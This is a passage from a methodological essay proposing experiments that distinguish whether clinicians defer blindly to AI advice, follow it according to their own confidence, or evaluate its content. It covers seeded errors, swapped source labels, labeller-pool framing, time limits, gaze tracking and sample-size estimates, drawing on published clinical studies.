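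The design also works for measurements. If the trainee measures a ventricle at 54 millimetres and the true figure is 48, the program can display 48 or 60, each six millimetres from the trainee's figure. A trainee who always moves halfway will enter 51 or 57, and the weight of advice will be 0.5 both times. A trainee who checks the marks should move further towards 48 than towards 60.

The study by Chanda and colleagues is the closest precedent, because its questions were multiple choice. The 44 decisions in which doctor and model were both wrong include the kind of case this test needs. But the model's errors occurred naturally, so the questions it got wrong may also have been harder for the doctors. Assigning the errors at random would remove that difference. Chanda and colleagues propose a related experiment in which right and wrong answers are shown with a source that supports the answer,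 a source that only concerns the same topic, a source that contradicts the answer, or no source. It would show whether doctors assess what a source establishes or are reassured simply because one is given.

### Choosing without knowing whose answer it is

In the second design, the trainee measures a set of ventricles and returns some months later. Each picture then appears with two pairs of marks, the trainee's own from the first session and the program's. The trainee chooses the better pair. For a third of the pictures, the pairs are unlabeled. For another third, the screen labels them correctly, and for the rest it swaps the labels, so the trainee's own 54 appears as the program's measurement and the program's 48 as the trainee's.

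When the sources are hidden, the trainee has no label to defer to, so this condition measures how well they can judge the marks. The other two conditions show whether the label changes the choice. A trainee who judges content will make the same choices in all three, apart from ordinary inconsistency. Under blanket deference, the trainee will choose whichever pair the screen attributes to the program, even when those marks are their own from the first session. Under confidence-weighted following, the label will matter mostly on pictures where the trainee felt unsure in the first session.

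A statistical model for paired choices can express this. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* used one, the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate the quality of outlines of brain tumours from physicians' blind choices between them, with allowances for each physician's leanings and for the difficulty of the case. For the present purpose it needs one more term:

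log-odds of choosing the machine's output = quality of machine's output − quality of own output + b × label

The label counts as 1 when it is correct, 0 when hidden and −1 when swapped. Suppose the machine's output is better by 0.5 on this scale. With b = 0, the trainee chooses it 62% of the time in all three conditions. With b = 1.5, the trainee chooses it 88% of the time when the labels are correct, 62% when they are hidden and 27% when they are swapped.

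Radiation oncologists have already done the part of this test in which the source is hidden. In *Clinical acceptability of automatically generated lymph node levels*, Maroongroge, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) had five of them outline regions of the neck on scans. More than six months later, the same oncologists compared a program's outlines with human ones, either their own or a colleague's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the program's outline in 47% of 525 comparisons and the human one in 17%, and in nearly all the others they found either acceptable. When the human outline was their own, they preferred it only 18% of the time. These specialists often chose the program's outline over their own when they could not have been deferring to it, so choosing a machine's output over one's own is not in itself a sign of deference.

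A preference in a blind comparison does not prove accuracy either. In the brain tumour study, physicians consistently preferred the program's outlines, although the program detected tumours less well than an attending radiation oncologist, mainly because it did poorly on very small ones. The design therefore needs a correct answer established independently of the participants' preferences.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* also hid the source, but the cardiologists reviewed a single initial assessment instead of choosing between two. When asked who had made it, they guessed correctly for 32% of the examinations, guessed incorrectly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

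The clinicians stayed close to the initial assessment they were shown, whether it came from AI or a sonographer. In the AI group, their final figure for the share of blood pumped out per beat differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points from the initial assessment and 6.3 points from an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same examination. In the sonographer group, the differences were 3.8 and 7.2 points. People can evidently rely on a first assessment because it is there, even without any special trust in machines. To separate this effect from trust in machines, the unlabelled choice could include another label that attributes one pair of marks to a colleague.

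### Three experts or three hundred

The third design directly tests whether clinicians judge the system's advice by how many specialists labelled its training images. Half of the clinicians read that 3 specialists labelled the images, and the other half read that 300 did. Both groups then see the same outputs, some correct and some with deliberately inserted errors. No one seems to have tried this with clinicians.

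If clinicians follow the system more often when it is described as having 300 labellers, the size of the labeller pool influences them. The size of the increase for wrong outputs shows whether they also check the advice. If they defer to any system with impressive backing, the 300-labeller description will raise the follow rate equally for wrong and right outputs. If their following is confidence-weighted, the same will happen, but mainly in cases where they are unsure. If they judge the content, they will follow right outputs more often than wrong ones whichever description they read, and the description should matter little when the answer is clear from the picture.

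An effect of pool size may be sensible, though, because someone who knows nothing else about two systems has some reason to expect more from the one with more labellers. The experiment therefore needs another pair of groups, who are also told that both systems achieved the same accuracy on the same test. If these clinicians still prefer the system with 300 labellers, they are using pool size as a heuristic, because the test result has made the number of labellers almost irrelevant.

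How irrelevant the pool's size becomes depends on the size of the test. Suppose a trainee expects the larger pool's system to be right 88% of the time and the smaller pool's 80%, each give or take 5 points, and then learns that both were right on 85% of 200 test pictures. Weighting expectation and result by their precision gives 85.6% and 84.0%, so a small preference for the larger pool's system remains reasonable. After a test on 2,000 pictures, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 points. The test should therefore be large, and it should use pictures like those in the experiment, since a clinician might reasonably think a bigger pool helps with unusual patients. The correct answers should not come from the experts who labelled the training pictures.

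If the preference disappears once clinicians know the accuracy, they were using pool size as a stand-in for accuracy. They may still be accepting every output without checking it, and only the comparison of right and wrong outputs tests for that.

### Interrupting the check

Checking takes more time and attention than following a rule of thumb. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review by Parasuraman and Manzey as showing that people are especially likely to skip independent verification when their mental load is high. In the fourth design, the trainee measures the ventricle without time pressure, and then the program's marks appear. The trainee has only a few seconds to accept or change the result on a random half of the pictures, and unlimited time on the rest.

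The time limit starts after the trainee's first answer, so it cannot affect how sure the trainee was of that answer. Under either blanket deference or confidence-weighted following, the limit should make little difference because there is no check to interrupt. If the trainee normally checks the marks, the limit should raise the follow rate for misplaced marks, bringing it closer to the rate for correct ones. Some trainees may check when they have time but fall back on a rule when they don't, so the unhurried condition shows their usual habit.

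Making the output harder to check should have a similar effect without a time limit. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. The program could show its marks on some pictures and only the number 48 on others. Without the marks, trainees who normally check them would lose most of their ability to reject wrong outputs, while trainees who never look at them would reject as many as before.

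An eye tracker adds a record of where the trainee looked after the output appeared. Under content evaluation, the trainee should look back at the heart wall near the program's marks. Under confidence-weighted following, they may look at the displayed confidence, and under blanket deference they may look straight at the button. Gaze is better evidence that a trainee did not check the marks than that they did, because a trainee can stare at a mark on the valve without recognising the valve. Even the absence of a look is not conclusive, since a trainee who has just measured the ventricle may remember where the wall was. Gaze is most informative when the experiment includes seeded errors, because a trainee who looks at misplaced marks and accepts them has a different problem from one who never looks.

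| Design and comparison | Blanket deference | Confidence-weighted following | Content evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options: B (right) or C (wrong) | Follows both equally | Follows both equally at any given level of confidence | Follows B more often |
| Unlabelled choice: correct labels added | Picks the machine's output | Picks the machine's output when unsure | Chooses as with sources hidden |
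| Unlabelled choice: labels swapped | Picks own old output, now labelled as the machine's | Does so when unsure | Chooses as with sources hidden |
| Pool of 3 or 300, accuracy unknown | Follows everything, or more from the larger pool, right or wrong alike | Follows the larger pool more when unsure, right or wrong alike | Follows right outputs more; pool matters little |
| Pool of 3 or 300, same proven accuracy | Any remaining effect of the pool is a heuristic | Any remaining effect is a heuristic, mostly when unsure | No effect of the pool |
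| Time limit after the output appears | No change | Little change | Follows more wrong outputs |
| Gaze after the output appears | Need not return to the picture | Rests on signs of confidence | Returns to the place the output describes |

Most clinicians probably won't fit any column exactly. A clinician might check the machine's advice when unsure and copy it otherwise, or check only outputs that look odd. Results for individual clinicians, or separate results for cases where clinicians felt sure and unsure, would therefore be more useful than an average over everyone.

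### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the researchers expect clinicians to follow right outputs 80% of the time and wrong ones 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people follow nearly everything and others nearly nothing. If each clinician makes ten decisions, all in one condition, and the correlation between two decisions by the same clinician is 0.2, the number has to grow by a factor known as the design effect:

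design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

This makes about 220 decisions per condition, or 22 to 23 clinicians in each. The pool-size design would need roughly this many per group, since telling the same person about both pools is awkward. In the three-option test, every clinician can see both right and wrong outputs, so personal leanings largely cancel out. With five decisions of each kind per person, about 13 clinicians would be enough, provided they all respond to wrong outputs in much the same way.

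These are counts of disagreement cases, and each clinician has to read more pictures than that to produce them. A doctor who is right 60% of the time, for example, has to read about 25 pictures to make ten initial errors. The pictures should also vary between clinicians as much as possible, because a result based on the same five misleading pictures may not hold for another five.

Blanket deference is also hard to test, because it predicts that clinicians will follow right and wrong outputs equally often, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. With 79 independent decisions per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points when follow rates are near 70% would take about 650 decisions per condition. Chanda and colleagues had 48 decisions in which a doctor was right and the model wrong, enough to show that doctors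 did not always defer but too few to estimate precisely how often they did.

### Cues that can replace a check

In a recent trial, warning cues improved physicians' decisions, but the result does not show how the physicians made them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues: the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

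If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. The trial cannot show which cue helped, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. It also cannot show that the cues led anyone to examine a case more closely. The colour of the light came from the average confidence of three language models, and red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. A physician who discarded every recommendation with a red light would have caught errors without reading the patient's history.

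Comparing four groups of physicians, shown neither cue, only the first, only the second, or both, would separate the two effects. The researchers could also show a misleading colour on a few cases to test whether the light replaces checking or prompts it. Physicians who rely on the colour will accept flawed recommendations marked green and reject sound ones marked red. If they use the colour only to decide where to look harder, they should still accept most of the sound recommendations marked red.

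### Does the clinician's judgement add anything?

Another kind of test uses existing records. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can estimate their risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine pieces of information. Patients who are identical on all nine receive the same score, and no algorithm that uses only those nine can tell them apart. If the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge still predict which of these patients will come to harm, the physicians must be using other information.

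The results suggested that they were, but most groups of identical patients were too small to support firm conclusions individually. For most values of the score, the physicians' decisions also remained informative among patients who shared it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the method to patients who are not identical but whom no model of a chosen type can usefully distinguish. Within each such group, they measure the covariance of the human judgement and the outcome, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. On a task with chest X-rays, they found that physicians could improve on the algorithms for nearly 30% of patients, even though the algorithms were at least as accurate as the physicians on average.

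These studies measure what a physician's judgement contains, which is a separate matter from what a physician does with advice. But the method would carry over. Researchers could group disagreement cases in which the machine gave the same output with the same confidence, and the clinician the same first answer with the same confidence, and then calculate:

Cov(output accepted, output correct, within the group)

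The covariance should be zero under either blanket deference or confidence-weighted following, and positive if clinicians successfully evaluate the advice's content. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because clinicians who tick "low" on a coarse four-point confidence scale may still differ in how unsure they are. On a task with two possible answers, that difference alone could make the covariance positive.

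### From the laboratory to the ward

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that studies of clinical AI concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the machine's own task, and so miss much of what makes a system useful or useless. Clinicians often adopt part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, but experiments record only acceptance or rejection. A hospital may use the system for alerts or for sorting patients, while the experiment presents it as a second opinion. The machine's task may also be a small part of the clinician's, so a wrong diagnosis that misleads a doctor in an experiment might, on a ward, lead that doctor to order a test that reveals the correct one. Clinicians also find unplanned uses, such as showing a colleague the machine's explanation to justify a decision.

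The objection applies more strongly to claims that a system benefits patients because it improved a reliance score than to experiments on how people reach a decision, which have to remove other influences to isolate one. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but use them in a more realistic workflow. In the ventricle example, the trainee would be able to repeat the scan or ask a senior, as well as accept or reject the figure. A trainee who asks for help mainly when the program's mark is on the valve has evaluated the output, but a simple follow rate would not show this.

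Laboratory figures are also weak evidence of how often juniors defer at work. Participants know that someone is watching, and experimenters usually plant errors far more often than a good program would make them. Sánchez makes the same point about the mammography study. Everett and colleagues add that written cases give doctors the history, examination and test results they would normally have to gather themselves.

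Hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence by having their own software store the trainee's first marks, the program's marks, the time between display and acceptance, and the measurement that went into the report. Senior readers could then remeasure a random sample of the images without seeing the trainee's or the program's measurements. Inserting errors into patients' reports would be indefensible, but researchers could insert as many as the experiment needs into a teaching list of old images with known answers. Trainees could work through that list in the same room and with the same interruptions as their ordinary list.

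When a system flags cases that score above a fixed threshold, researchers can study something close to an experiment without changing care. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, as they were for the radiologists with the red triangles, so a jump in the diagnosis rate at that point measures the flag's effect. A hospital could compare the jump for junior and senior clinicians, or for quiet and busy shifts. With later biopsies or follow-up scans, it could also check whether the flag influenced clinicians as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right.
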